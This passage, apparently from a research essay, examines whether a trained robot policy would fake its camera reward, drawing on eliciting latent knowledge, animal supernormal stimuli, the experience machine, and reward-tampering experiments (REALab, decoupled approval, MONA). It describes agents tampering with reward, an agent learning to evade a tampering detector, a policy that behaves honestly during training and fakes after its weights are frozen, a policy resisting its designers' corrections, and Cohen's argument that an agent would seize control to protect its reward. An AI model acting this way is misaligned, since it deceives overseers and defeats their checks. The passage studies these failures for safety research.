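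What a network learns before the task begins seems to matter more. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that learning a hard feature first can eliminate an easy feature's dominance inside a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that image networks rely less on shortcuts when their feature-extracting layers learned from data without the shortcut. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining already supplies part of the complicated predictor, so training on the task has less length to add. But *What shapes feature representations?* warns that pretraining can also suppress features that a later task needs.

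Changing the training objective can also reduce viewpoint shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) did this by training policies to predict their own future internal representations while suppressing information about the viewpoint. The robot policies in these studies learned mainly by copying demonstrations, and they used the shortcut to identify which task to do. None of the studies tested whether a policy aimed at an object or at its image.

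### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) analyses a similar choice in a network that answers questions. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One network, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show, given the video so far and a proposed series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. Actions that make the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken it can look as good as actions that stop the thief.

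To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two kinds of reporter give all the right answers in training. A *direct translator* puts into words how the predictor's model of the world represents the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Their answers differ when tampering would fool the person. The same two possibilities exist for a robot's policy if it ranks its options with an internal test for success. The test could use the policy's belief about the block or the image the policy predicts.

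Christiano and colleagues worry about the human simulator partly for the reason Wentworth gave about diamonds. People supply the labels, so training rewards a network for copying their mistakes. Even without mistakes, the human simulator might be simpler than a direct translator. It needs a model of how people interpret videos, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. A direct translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's concepts. If the predictor represents individual atoms, the translator may need long rules just to count the people in a room. The essay *a problem and three ideas* adds that a good enough world model already includes the training process, so a dishonest network only has to point to the part that represents what goes into the training set.

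This doesn't imply that training would usually produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail. They consider several penalties that might make training favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses more, drawn from 197 proposals submitted to a competition.

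| What to penalize | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs no complete model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translation is more complex |
| Computation time | It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to imitate |
| Using late steps of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before the final video | If a thief will steal only when undetectable, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
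| Working with many predictors | It fits one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the video | A human simulator can check for its own predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency between cases | Human conclusions about similar cases may clash | A reporter can learn to look consistent |
| Abrupt changes of answer | Small changes in the world should rarely change the truth much | Small changes inside the predictor may stand for large ones in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |

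Another proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Some of these counterexamples need quite special assumptions. Christiano and colleagues concede that a clever set of training cases might make human simulation too slow to compete.

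### When the labels are always right

The analogy with the robot fails because a simulator can supply labels for cases in which people watching the video couldn't tell what had happened. Christiano and colleagues say that a "ground truth label" covering such cases would favour the direct translator.

In one of the center's examples, a thief raises a screen that displays the undisturbed room so fast that the whole movement falls between two frames of the video, and nobody watching could notice it. But a simulator can calculate motion in much finer steps than the camera's frames, and it stores the positions of the screen and the diamond throughout. During training on true-state labels, a reporter that judged by the video would be marked wrong in every such case.

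True-state labels also change what follows from the argument that an AI's goal may point to what goes into the training set. In the simulator, the argument implies a policy that pursues reward. Because that reward depends on the true state, the policy has no reason to fake an image.

But a different bad solution can replace the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but a reporter that reasons as well as possible within the human understanding of the world fails only when the tampering relies on something no person understands. The equivalent for the robot is a policy that reasons as well as possible within the simulator's physics and uses the history reward as its test of success. Within the simulator, no other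 test can do better on the same observations, so training on the true-state reward never selects against this policy.

### Failures the simulator leaves out

Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A typical simulated camera has no transistors, because it is a function that calculates an image from the positions of the objects, the lights and the lens. Engineers can add cards, dirt and random noise to the simulation. But a real image also passes through a sensor chip, a cable, compression software and memory, and each of these can fail in ways that no training episode contained, so even perfect labels don't cover these failures.

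The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares sensor tampering to Carmichael numbers, which pass a test for primes without being prime. If n is prime and a is a number that shares no factor with it, then dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Almost every composite n fails this test for some such a, but Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for all of them. Primes stand for real events, and Carmichael numbers stand for tampering that produces the same readings in a different way.

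The same example shows how little perfect labels can achieve when the training set lacks the decisive cases. There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, so a training set of 10,000 numbers drawn at random from that range would contain 0.43 of them on average, and most such sets would contain none. On those sets, a network that had learned the remainder test and one that had learned what a prime is would both match every label.

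Adding more kinds of failure to the simulator should help for the same reason that adding viewpoints does. A policy trained with covered lenses, frozen images and swapped cables could learn a separate exception for each. With enough kinds of failure, it becomes simpler to learn one general rule, which is to ignore the camera when its images no longer depend on what is in front of it. That rule would also cover a memory fault that never occurred in training, if the policy could detect that the images no longer changed with the scene. But the engineers' list of failures is finite, and it may not include enough of them to make the general rule simpler than the separate exceptions.

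The policy must also be able to represent the failure as a possibility. If it has learned only from a simulator in which images never come from faulty memory, its best explanation for a corrupted image may be that the block is in the hole. Even a policy with goals about the world would then stop work.

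## What do evolution and human motives suggest?

Natural selection resembles training on a true-state reward because it depends on what really happens to an animal. Genes become more common when the animals that carry them survive and reproduce. An animal gets no nutrition from something that only looks like food, just as a robot gets no reward for covering its lens with a picture. If such a process reliably produced goals about the world, we should see those goals in animals and people.

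The comparison is complicated because many animals learn during their lives, and they learn from signals in their brains rather than from their number of descendants. These signals depend partly on the senses, so something sweet can trigger them without containing any sugar. Selection on real outcomes therefore shaped people, but each person learns from something like a sensor-based reward. A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen is more like an animal that acts on inborn responses.

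### Beetles, gulls and sweeteners

In 1983 the biologists Gwynne and Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how they placed four bottles on open ground, two of which attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. Another male clung to its bottle while ants bit its genitals. According to Scientific American's *Ignobel Prize Winner*, the bottles resemble a plump, healthy female but are browner and shinier than any real one.

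Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, meaning that it provokes a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for. For example, a gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to make the parent bring up food, but it pecks faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the end.

Tinbergen and Perdeck, who discovered this in 1950, suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where it looks long and thin. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this idea on 31 chicks from an incubator, about a day old on average. Each chick saw the striped rod and two card models of a gull's head, one from the side and one from below. The results did little to support the idea. In other tests, chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so they may peck at the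 rod because it looks like food.

A simple test for success could give a robot a similar preference. The network described earlier detects a filled hole by adding up the red values of 25 pixels. If each pixel has a red value of 0.7 when the block is in the hole, and every weight is 1, the sum is 17.5. A bright red card that gives every pixel a value of 1 raises the sum to 25. A policy that sought the highest possible sum would prefer the card to any real block, even if it had never seen a card in training.

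The beetles and gulls may be mistaken, though. A male beetle that takes a bottle for a female could still want a female, and a chick that takes a rod for a worm could still want food. These cases show that selection on real outcomes can tie behaviour to a few visible features, but not that the animal would choose those features if it knew the real thing was missing.

No glass bottles existed while the beetles' mating behaviour evolved, so a male lost nothing by approaching anything large, brown and shiny. But experience can correct some of these responses. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks quickly adjust what they peck at, which a frozen policy could not do. Some exaggerated signals also fail to work. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that recordings of begging cuckoo chicks did not make barn swallows bring more food, and that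 the males brought less.

People give clearer evidence, because they can know what they are getting. Someone who chooses an artificially sweetened drink usually knows it contains almost no sugar, and wants the taste without the energy that sweetness used to indicate. The drinker resembles a robot that knowingly turns the card over to get the image of a filled hole. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as another example, since manufacturers adjust its sugar and fat for the greatest effect.

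Addictive drugs bypass even taste and act on the brain's reward system, so wanting them is closer to a reward-directed goal. Yet many people avoid these drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and some people who are addicted take medicines that make the drug less rewarding. Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* mentions disulfiram for alcohol and naltrexone for opioids, and describes people who take them as editing their own reward function to match their values.

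### Parents and the experience machine

Parents seem to have goals about the world. Suppose parents had to choose between having a healthy child but being falsely told the child was sick, and having a sick child but being falsely told the child was healthy. Most would choose the healthy child, even though they would expect to feel worse, because they care about how the child really is.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more general test in 1974. He described a machine that could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Inside, you would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. The machine is relevant to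 the robot's case because it offers better observations in exchange for a worse state.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine when researchers ask them. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students surveyed (84%) preferred reality. But some refused for reasons unrelated to valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine would malfunction. Someone with that worry may care only about experiences and expect the machine to provide bad ones.

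Others may have refused because they prefer whatever life they already have, which is called *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking three groups of 24 students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in a machine, and to choose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard argues that status quo bias and aversion to risk undermine Nozick's conclusion. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the student knew, so attachment to people could produce the same answers.

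Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had come from the machine. Only about 45% of some 80 students said Boris should choose reality. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 12 percentage points of the roughly 40-point drop to making neither life the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions.

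In that version, the machine also offered a much happier life. A person can value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of these, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose the real life. The survey didn't let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rowland replies that people also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

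Rowland's version is the most useful for judging goals about the world, because the two lives are equally pleasant but differ in whether they are real. Weijers's version adds a reward for choosing the illusion, and many people then choose the illusion. Together, the answers suggest that people value both what is true and what they experience. Turner expected a similar mixture of values in an AI trained to seek diamonds.

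People may value other people more than any other part of reality. Weijers asked 140 people about entering a machine, and 58% refused. In a version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and only 32% of participants refused. In both versions, the machine would provide convincing copies of family and friends. The difference could mean that people refuse the machine to keep their real relationships, which would be a goal about the world. But life outside would also be lonelier once family and friends had gone, so even someone who cared only about experiences would have more reason to enter.

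### Did evolution or learning make people refuse?

If people learn their attachment to reality during their lives, we might expect other learning systems to develop it too. But if evolution built it in, learning alone might not reproduce it. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay argued that evolution built it in, giving the example of a mathematician who would probably refuse a drug that produced the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis.

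The reader then imagined two buttons. Each makes a rabbit disappear and gives the person who pressed it a pill that erases the memory, but one also causes the rabbit pain. The person will feel the same afterwards either way, yet they can still prefer to spare the rabbit. The reader concluded that reinforcement learning within a life can only teach an agent to care about its own rewards, so caring about the world must come from a process outside the agent, such as evolution, or from imitating others. Evolution can also select against fatal mistakes, which no individual can learn from.

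Byrnes agreed that evolution supplies basic rewards, such as those for satisfying curiosity and for being admired, but argued that ordinary learning explains the rest. Under the learning rule described earlier, people come to want the real events that preceded reward. The mathematician wants to work out something important and to be admired for it. They would accept a pill that led to both, even if they never proved the Riemann hypothesis. They would refuse a false memory of the proof, because it offers neither. They would also refuse a pill that produced the same pleasure directly, much as they would refuse cocaine, because they judge the plan by the values they have before taking it.

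Another commenter gave the example of a captured revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret. They suspected that evolution had built part of human motivation to rank states of the world and resist further change. Byrnes answered that the desire for admiration is also a reward and can outweigh pain.

Both accounts explain why people refuse a drug they have never tried. Byrnes's account needs fewer special mechanisms, but evolution still matters. Byrnes says that human social rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens, so undeserved admiration may not feel rewarding. He uses this to explain why some people would refuse credit for a proof that someone else secretly gave them, though he admits that nobody yet knows how the brain produces these rewards. A reward for putting a block in a hole doesn't depend on the robot's thoughts in this way, so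 we can't assume that the robot will care about an unseen block as a parent cares about an absent child.

If the reader is right, training on a true-state reward still has the advantage that the simulator's reward changes the policy from outside, as selection changes a species. But selection also produced the beetles that court bottles, so changing a policy from outside does not guarantee that its goals will be about the world.

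### A light that shows the score

Selection has always favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. One explanation is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not easily make them care about it directly. A thought experiment from an online discussion about trained goals imagines that they had a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants.

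The light would help people judge which actions were worth taking. But they might also come to want the light itself, and only later discover that a physical process calculated when to turn it on. They would then have a reason to tamper with that process.

Another participant asked how anyone could calculate such a score, since the effect of joining a start-up on a person's fitness depends on what they do afterwards. This is a real difficulty for the biological version, but in a simulator the designers already have a score they could show to the policy.

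As long as the light is always accurate, selection cannot favour wanting descendants over wanting the light. If someone finds a way to switch on the light by hand, people who want the light will start to leave fewer descendants, but selection will take generations to have much effect.

A robot that never sees its reward still has something close to this light, because the image of a filled hole appears almost exactly when the robot gets the reward. But even a policy with a goal about the block needs the image to find the block, whereas the light would show people only their score.

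### What carries over to trained networks

The beetles show that selection based on real outcomes can leave animals dependent on appearances if their ancestors never encountered fakes. The same should be true of networks, because it requires only that training never penalize the mistake. But training can correct such a mistake much faster than evolution can, because it adjusts the policy's own weights after every batch of attempts, while selection changes the genes that guide how a brain develops.

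Human attachment to reality is harder to transfer. People have several senses, years of experience with misleading appearances, other people who correct them, and social rewards that no one has reproduced. A small policy that starts from random weights and learns one task through one camera has none of these, so the beetle is probably the better comparison. A large network that learns about objects and deception before its first reward is more like a person, because it can at least represent the difference between a filled hole and a picture of one.

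## Would the policy tamper once its reward came through sensors?

A real table has no stored coordinates, so the engineers have to compute the robot's reward from the camera image. Holding a picture of a filled hole in front of the lens still takes two steps, each with a penalty of 0.01, but it now earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. Faking therefore returns 0.98, about 0.18 more than honest work, which still returns about 0.8. How a policy trained in the simulator responds to this difference depends on its goal and on what happens to it next.

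If the engineers freeze the policy, a world-directed one keeps pushing the block. An observation-directed policy holds up the picture if it knows what the picture does. A reward-directed policy holds up the picture if it believes the camera still produces a score. If it believes nobody scores it any more, its goal gives it no reason to do either, and it may keep pushing the block out of habit.

If the engineers keep training the policy on the camera's score, each rewarded fake makes the next one more likely, so the policy's goal mainly affects how soon it first tries the picture. An observation-directed policy tries it as soon as it understands the trick, and a reward-directed policy tries it once it works out that the score now comes from the camera. A world-directed policy tries it only by accident.

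A more capable policy might also know that training will change it, and plan with this in mind.

| Goal | Frozen policy | Policy still in training | Policy that foresees its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-directed | pushes the block | pushes the block until an accidental fake earns reward | pushes the block and avoids trying the picture |
| Observation-directed | fakes the image | fakes the image, and training strengthens the habit | fakes the image, unless people would notice and correct it |
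| Reward-directed | fakes the image if it believes a score still exists | fakes the image once it knows where the score comes from | fakes the image, unless people would notice and correct it |

A world-directed policy with this foresight expects that being rewarded for one fake would make it fake more often and leave more holes empty, so it has a reason not to try faking. The same reasoning could lead it to resist its designers' corrections. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan around future changes to their objective, and so may try to prevent them, from agents that plan as if their objective will stay the same, and so have no motive to prevent changes.

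Foresight can also protect a goal about observations. If a policy with this goal understood its situation in the simulator, it would expect the true-state reward to penalize using the picture and so weaken its goal. It could leave the picture alone, push the block throughout training, and start faking after the engineers froze its weights. The penalty of 0.82 per fake would not correct this policy, because it would never fake during training.

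Even a world-directed policy might interfere with the camera. Suppose dust on the lens hides a filled hole. A successful push then earns nothing, and training makes the policy less likely to push. A policy that foresees this could push the block in and then hold up the picture, so that the camera correctly registers a filled hole. This takes twelve steps and returns 0.88. But it also gives the learning algorithm an example in which holding up the picture earned reward, and skipping the push would raise the return to 0.98.

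### How long would an honest start last?

Continued training rewards faking only if the policy sometimes tries it. Suppose the policy holds up the picture with probability p when one is within reach. In a simple policy-gradient method with learning rate η, each opportunity changes the log-odds of faking, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of

η × 0.18 × p(1 − p).

The factor p makes the change very slow while faking is rare. If η is 0.1, a policy that starts by faking at 1% of opportunities needs about 6,000 opportunities to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 56,000. If a picture is within reach in one episode out of a hundred, that is about 600,000 and 5.6 million episodes. The calculation uses average updates, so a lucky early attempt could shorten the delay considerably.

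Starting with goals about the world can therefore delay tampering by keeping p small, and may prevent it altogether. Suppose the robot would hold up the picture only if it made two precise movements by accident, each with a probability of 0.001. That would happen at one opportunity in a million. A million episodes contain 10,000 opportunities, so the chance that the robot tries the picture even once is about 1%.

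The robot's design affects these odds. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidental tampering becomes more likely when a single action can do a lot. A robot with a command for "lift the nearest card to the camera" can discover the trick in one action instead of two. They also expect it to be more common when the agent has to handle the things that produce its feedback. The robot's camera points at where the arm works, so the arm will often pass in front of it.

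A policy that judges plans with a learned value function has some further protection because, as *Reward Function Design* points out, that function can differ from the true reward function in new situations. If the robot tried the picture in the simulator, its value function rates the picture at −0.02, and replacing the reward doesn't change that estimate until the robot carries out the plan. But with the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, three accidental fakes would raise the estimate to 0.48, 0.73 and then 0.855, above the 0.8 for pushing.

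The delay could also disappear if the learning algorithm can train the policy on simulated experience. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that evolution can test a behaviour only by letting animals live with it, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can generate hypothetical cases and adjust the policy to them. If the algorithm has learned that the camera image determines the reward, it can simulate using the picture. The policy might then learn to fake before the real arm has ever touched a picture.

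### A model of the incentive

Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with a reward's inputs in general terms. The state at time t is S_t, and the observation is

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t),

where Θ_t represents the current relationship between the sensor and the features of the world that matter for the task. The reward depends on the observations. Some changes in Θ_t are harmless, such as those that occur when an agent turns its head. The agent tampers if it moves Θ_t outside the range the designers intended.

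The definition refers to features that matter for the task because a camera with a picture in front of it still works correctly. It shows what is in front of the lens, but the image no longer depends on the state of the hole.

In this model, an agent has a reason to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. For a camera-based reward, the chain of causes is

action → Θ → observation → reward.

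This chain means the agent could have a reason to tamper, but we need the actual returns, 0.98 and 0.8, to know that tampering gives the higher return. With a true-state reward, the last link is missing, so the observation can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that in such cases an agent's only reason to influence an observation is to make it more informative. So in the simulator, the robot has a reason to wipe a dirty lens but no reason to cover a clean one.

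An agent has less incentive to tamper with a sensor it shares with the reward, because it may need the information that tampering would destroy. Suppose the camera views two holes and a lamp that shows which hole the robot should fill in each round. If the robot covers the lens with a picture of one of the holes filled, it can no longer see the lamp. The picture still shows the correct hole filled in half the rounds, so the robot earns an average of 0.5 per round. It would earn 0.8 by doing the task, so tampering lowers its reward.

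If the robot has a second camera of its own, it can watch the lamp and hold the right picture in front of the reward camera each time. Faking then returns 0.98 again. A shared camera also gives weak protection if the robot can peel off the picture, check the lamp and put the picture back, which might take only a few steps. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that sharing a sensor only "somewhat" curtails the incentive.

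In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent gets more reward by tampering, even though this obscures its view. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the fakes move with it, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, which it can do without seeing what is really there.

The model assumes an agent that optimizes the reward it observes, so it describes what a reward-directed policy would do and which way further training pushes any policy. It doesn't predict that a frozen policy with a goal about the block will start covering the camera.

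### What agents did when they could corrupt their reward

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind tested agents in REALab, a simulator that stores each reward as the distance between two movable blocks, a base block and an offset block. Moving the offset block corrupts the reward for one time step, while moving the base block corrupts every later reward.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used a task in which an agent with a first-person view collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple is worth 10, but it lies behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The team counted an episode as tampering if the reward stored in the blocks ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

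The study compared an agent trained on the true rewards with one trained on the rewards it read from the blocks. It also tested a penalty from a neural network that detected tampering.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |

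The agent trained on readings from the blocks largely ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The detector did not help for long, although it had caught every tampering episode when the team tested it on another agent. The new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

The agent trained on true rewards most closely resembles a policy that has just left the simulator. The team fixed its network and tested it in a world with movable blocks, where it moved them far enough to count as tampering in only 6% of episodes. Since it gained nothing by moving them, it probably did so by accident while collecting apples. The low tampering rate fits a goal about the world, but it also fits an agent that never learned that the blocks mattered. Testing how long its honest behaviour would last would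 require continuing its training with rewards from the blocks.

The results are averages over just two training runs per method, each tested on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for most methods, but by 20% for the agents trained on rewards read from the blocks.

#### Separating the action from the question

Uesato and colleagues also tested a training method that removes the incentive to tamper under certain conditions. It uses *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Ordinarily, the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, so an action that corrupts the rating can raise its own rating. In *decoupled approval*, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the algorithm uses that rating to update only the rated action.

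Suppose the supervisor rates pushing at 0.8 and holding up the picture at −0.02, and that holding up the picture adds 1 to the next rating that arrives. With ordinary approval, holding up the picture gets 0.98 and beats pushing. With decoupled approval, holding up the picture adds 1 to the rating of whichever action the robot asked about. So when the robot holds up the picture, pushing gets 1.8 and holding up the picture gets 0.98. Otherwise, they get 0.8 and −0.02. Pushing is ahead by 0.82 in both cases.

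The proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(k) be the correct rating of the action k that the agent asks about, and let c be the corruption caused by the action it carries out. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability that the policy produces k, and ∇ is the direction of change in the network's parameters. The two expectations in the last term separate because the agent chooses the two actions independently. The second of them is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The corruption therefore has no effect on average.

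With policy gradients, agents tampered in 18% of episodes when trained with ordinary approval, and in 6% when trained with decoupled approval or on the true rewards. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the rates were 26% with ordinary approval and 12% with decoupled approval. The agents with ordinary approval tampered mainly when they came across a block on their way to an apple. They were trained only on the immediate rating of each action, so training did not encourage them to seek out blocks.

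The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every rating, so a fake that raised the rating of one action would still work. The supervisor must also know which actions are good. In these experiments, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the method transferred knowledge from a setting without tampering to one where tampering was possible.

#### Blocking a camera

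The grid game in *MONA* shows that a neural network can learn a longer tampering plan, in which the agent hides a hole from a camera so it can push in more than one block. The usual grid is four by four, with the hole in one corner and the camera looking along the hole's row. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so step penalties total at most 0.5, while a second block in the hole is worth 1. Blocking the camera therefore increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to do it.

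In the version with a neural network, the experimenters trained each kind of agent ten times with PPO. On average, agents given ordinary training converged on blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks. The experimenters also used the paper's own method, which trains each action on its immediate reward plus a supervisor's rating of how useful the action seems for later. The ratings came from a policy that pushes in one block and stops. These agents learned to push in just one block, because a reward later in the episode did not strengthen the earlier decision to block the camera.

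This method also worked on a policy that already blocked the camera every time. The policy learned to stop in about as many training steps as a new policy needed to learn the task. Training can therefore reverse a habit of tampering if it no longer rewards the plan to block the camera. The opposite experiment would start with an honest policy and give it ordinary training, which would be closer to the robot's situation.

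In another variation, the grid had four partly transparent blocks, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to hide the hole. The more blocks it needed, the longer the training horizon could be before the agent began to tamper. These agents were computed exactly instead of learned by a network, so the result is about which plans get the most reward at each horizon. Still, it suggests that making a camera harder to cover helps most when the training horizon is short.

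### Can an agent rule out that reward itself is the goal?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to tamper with its reward by trying to work out what that reward refers to. In the interview, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could suppose that its reward equals the number on the box (Cohen's *distal* model) or the number the camera reads (the *proximal* model). Both models fit all its past rewards. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it will find that its reward matches the number on the paper.

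The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person would, plans rationally under uncertainty, does not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal model, and loses little by experimenting. These four assumptions are enough to make the robot try the picture. Cohen adds two more, that the agent can gain control of its reward and that it can overcome people who try to stop it, and concludes that the agent would then try to take over the world to protect its reward.

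We can calculate how strongly the robot would have to believe in the distal model to leave the picture alone. Let w be the probability it assigns to the reward depending on the image instead of the block, and suppose it expects N more episodes with a picture in reach. If the reward depends on the block, testing the picture once costs 0.82. If the reward depends on the image, the robot gains 0.18 in that episode and in each later one. The test is worthwhile when

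w × 0.18N > (1 − w) × 0.82.

The robot would need to think the image hypothesis only about 0.5% likely with 1,000 episodes ahead, but about 48% likely with five. This is why Cohen regards agents that care only about the near future as safer.

Cohen accepts that the argument fails for an agent that plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that checks whether the agent has won, and no move on the board would help test the second hypothesis. Similarly, a robot policy trained only in a simulator has no reason to hypothesize a program that reads the block's coordinates. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so a hypothesis about its own camera adds little complexity.

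#### What a history of true-state reward rules out

The interviewers ask whether people could teach the agent the distal model by holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling it that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this would require a signal, such as a button. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks this approach might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent dismisses it, and would like people to investigate the idea.

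A true-state reward does better than the button because it is still correct when a picture covers the lens. If the robot covers the lens with a picture in the simulator and gets no reward, it has evidence against the hypothesis that its reward depends on the image. Such a test can't provide evidence against the hypothesis that the goal is whatever number the scoring program returns, because that number is the reward in every episode.

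The robot's training can therefore make it less likely to aim at images without making it less likely to aim at reward. If it aims at reward, it will have a reason to hold up the picture once it learns that the scoring program on the real table reads a camera. Its experience in the simulator doesn't count against this plan, because the scoring program there read the true state.

#### Why a policy might not want its reward

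Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by methods such as PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If the robot was attending to the block and the hole when it earned reward, training strengthens its tendency to act on blocks and holes. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward, which the robot may never have had. If the robot later learns that holding up the picture would earn it a reward of 1, it has no more reason to do so than Byrnes's agent has to pull the wire out of the wall.

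Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they describe different kinds of agent. Cohen's agent treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue, so it can still revise its goal. Turner's policy already has motives, and reward changes them only by updating the network. The robot's history of true-state reward supports Turner's argument, because training has never reinforced a decision to fake an image. However, a goal about observations would get the same protection.

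Hear This Idea's interviewers put Turner's view to Cohen. He replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what counts as success in each. To do that, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He also argues that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

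The second reply is weaker for the robot in its simulator, where a policy that tries to fill holes can earn as much as one that tries to earn reward. On the real table, a policy that tries to fill holes earns 0.8 when a picture is available, and only a policy that fakes the image earns 0.98. If training there continues until the policy gets close to the highest possible reward, the policy must have started faking the image.

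Cohen also thinks the dispute is partly about wording. Cohen might describe a chess program as convinced that reward comes only from winning, while others would say that it wants to win. Both descriptions predict the same moves. Cohen prefers the first because it draws attention to the strong inductive bias such a conviction requires.

The researcher Leo Gao distinguishes what a learning algorithm optimizes from the goals of its policy, which resolves much of the remaining disagreement. On the real table, the algorithm adjusts the network to raise the camera's score, even if the policy's only goal is to fill holes and it has no concept of a score. Turner's argument is about the policy's goals. It gives good reason to expect that a policy with goals about the world will leave the picture alone if its weights are frozen. It gives much less assurance if training continues, because the algorithm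 can reinforce behavior that fakes the picture even if faking it was never the policy's goal.

### Does it matter whether the policy sees its reward?

A frozen policy that receives only images cannot detect that the reward has changed. If the policy also has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, it can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed.

Suppose the simulator has two holes, and in each episode only one of them earns reward. A policy that sees its rewards could learn to try a hole and then repeat whatever earned reward. This rule is safe in the simulator, because holding up a picture never earns reward there. On the real table, the robot might hold up a picture by accident and see a reward of 1. The same rule would lead it to hold up the picture again, even though the engineers had frozen its network.

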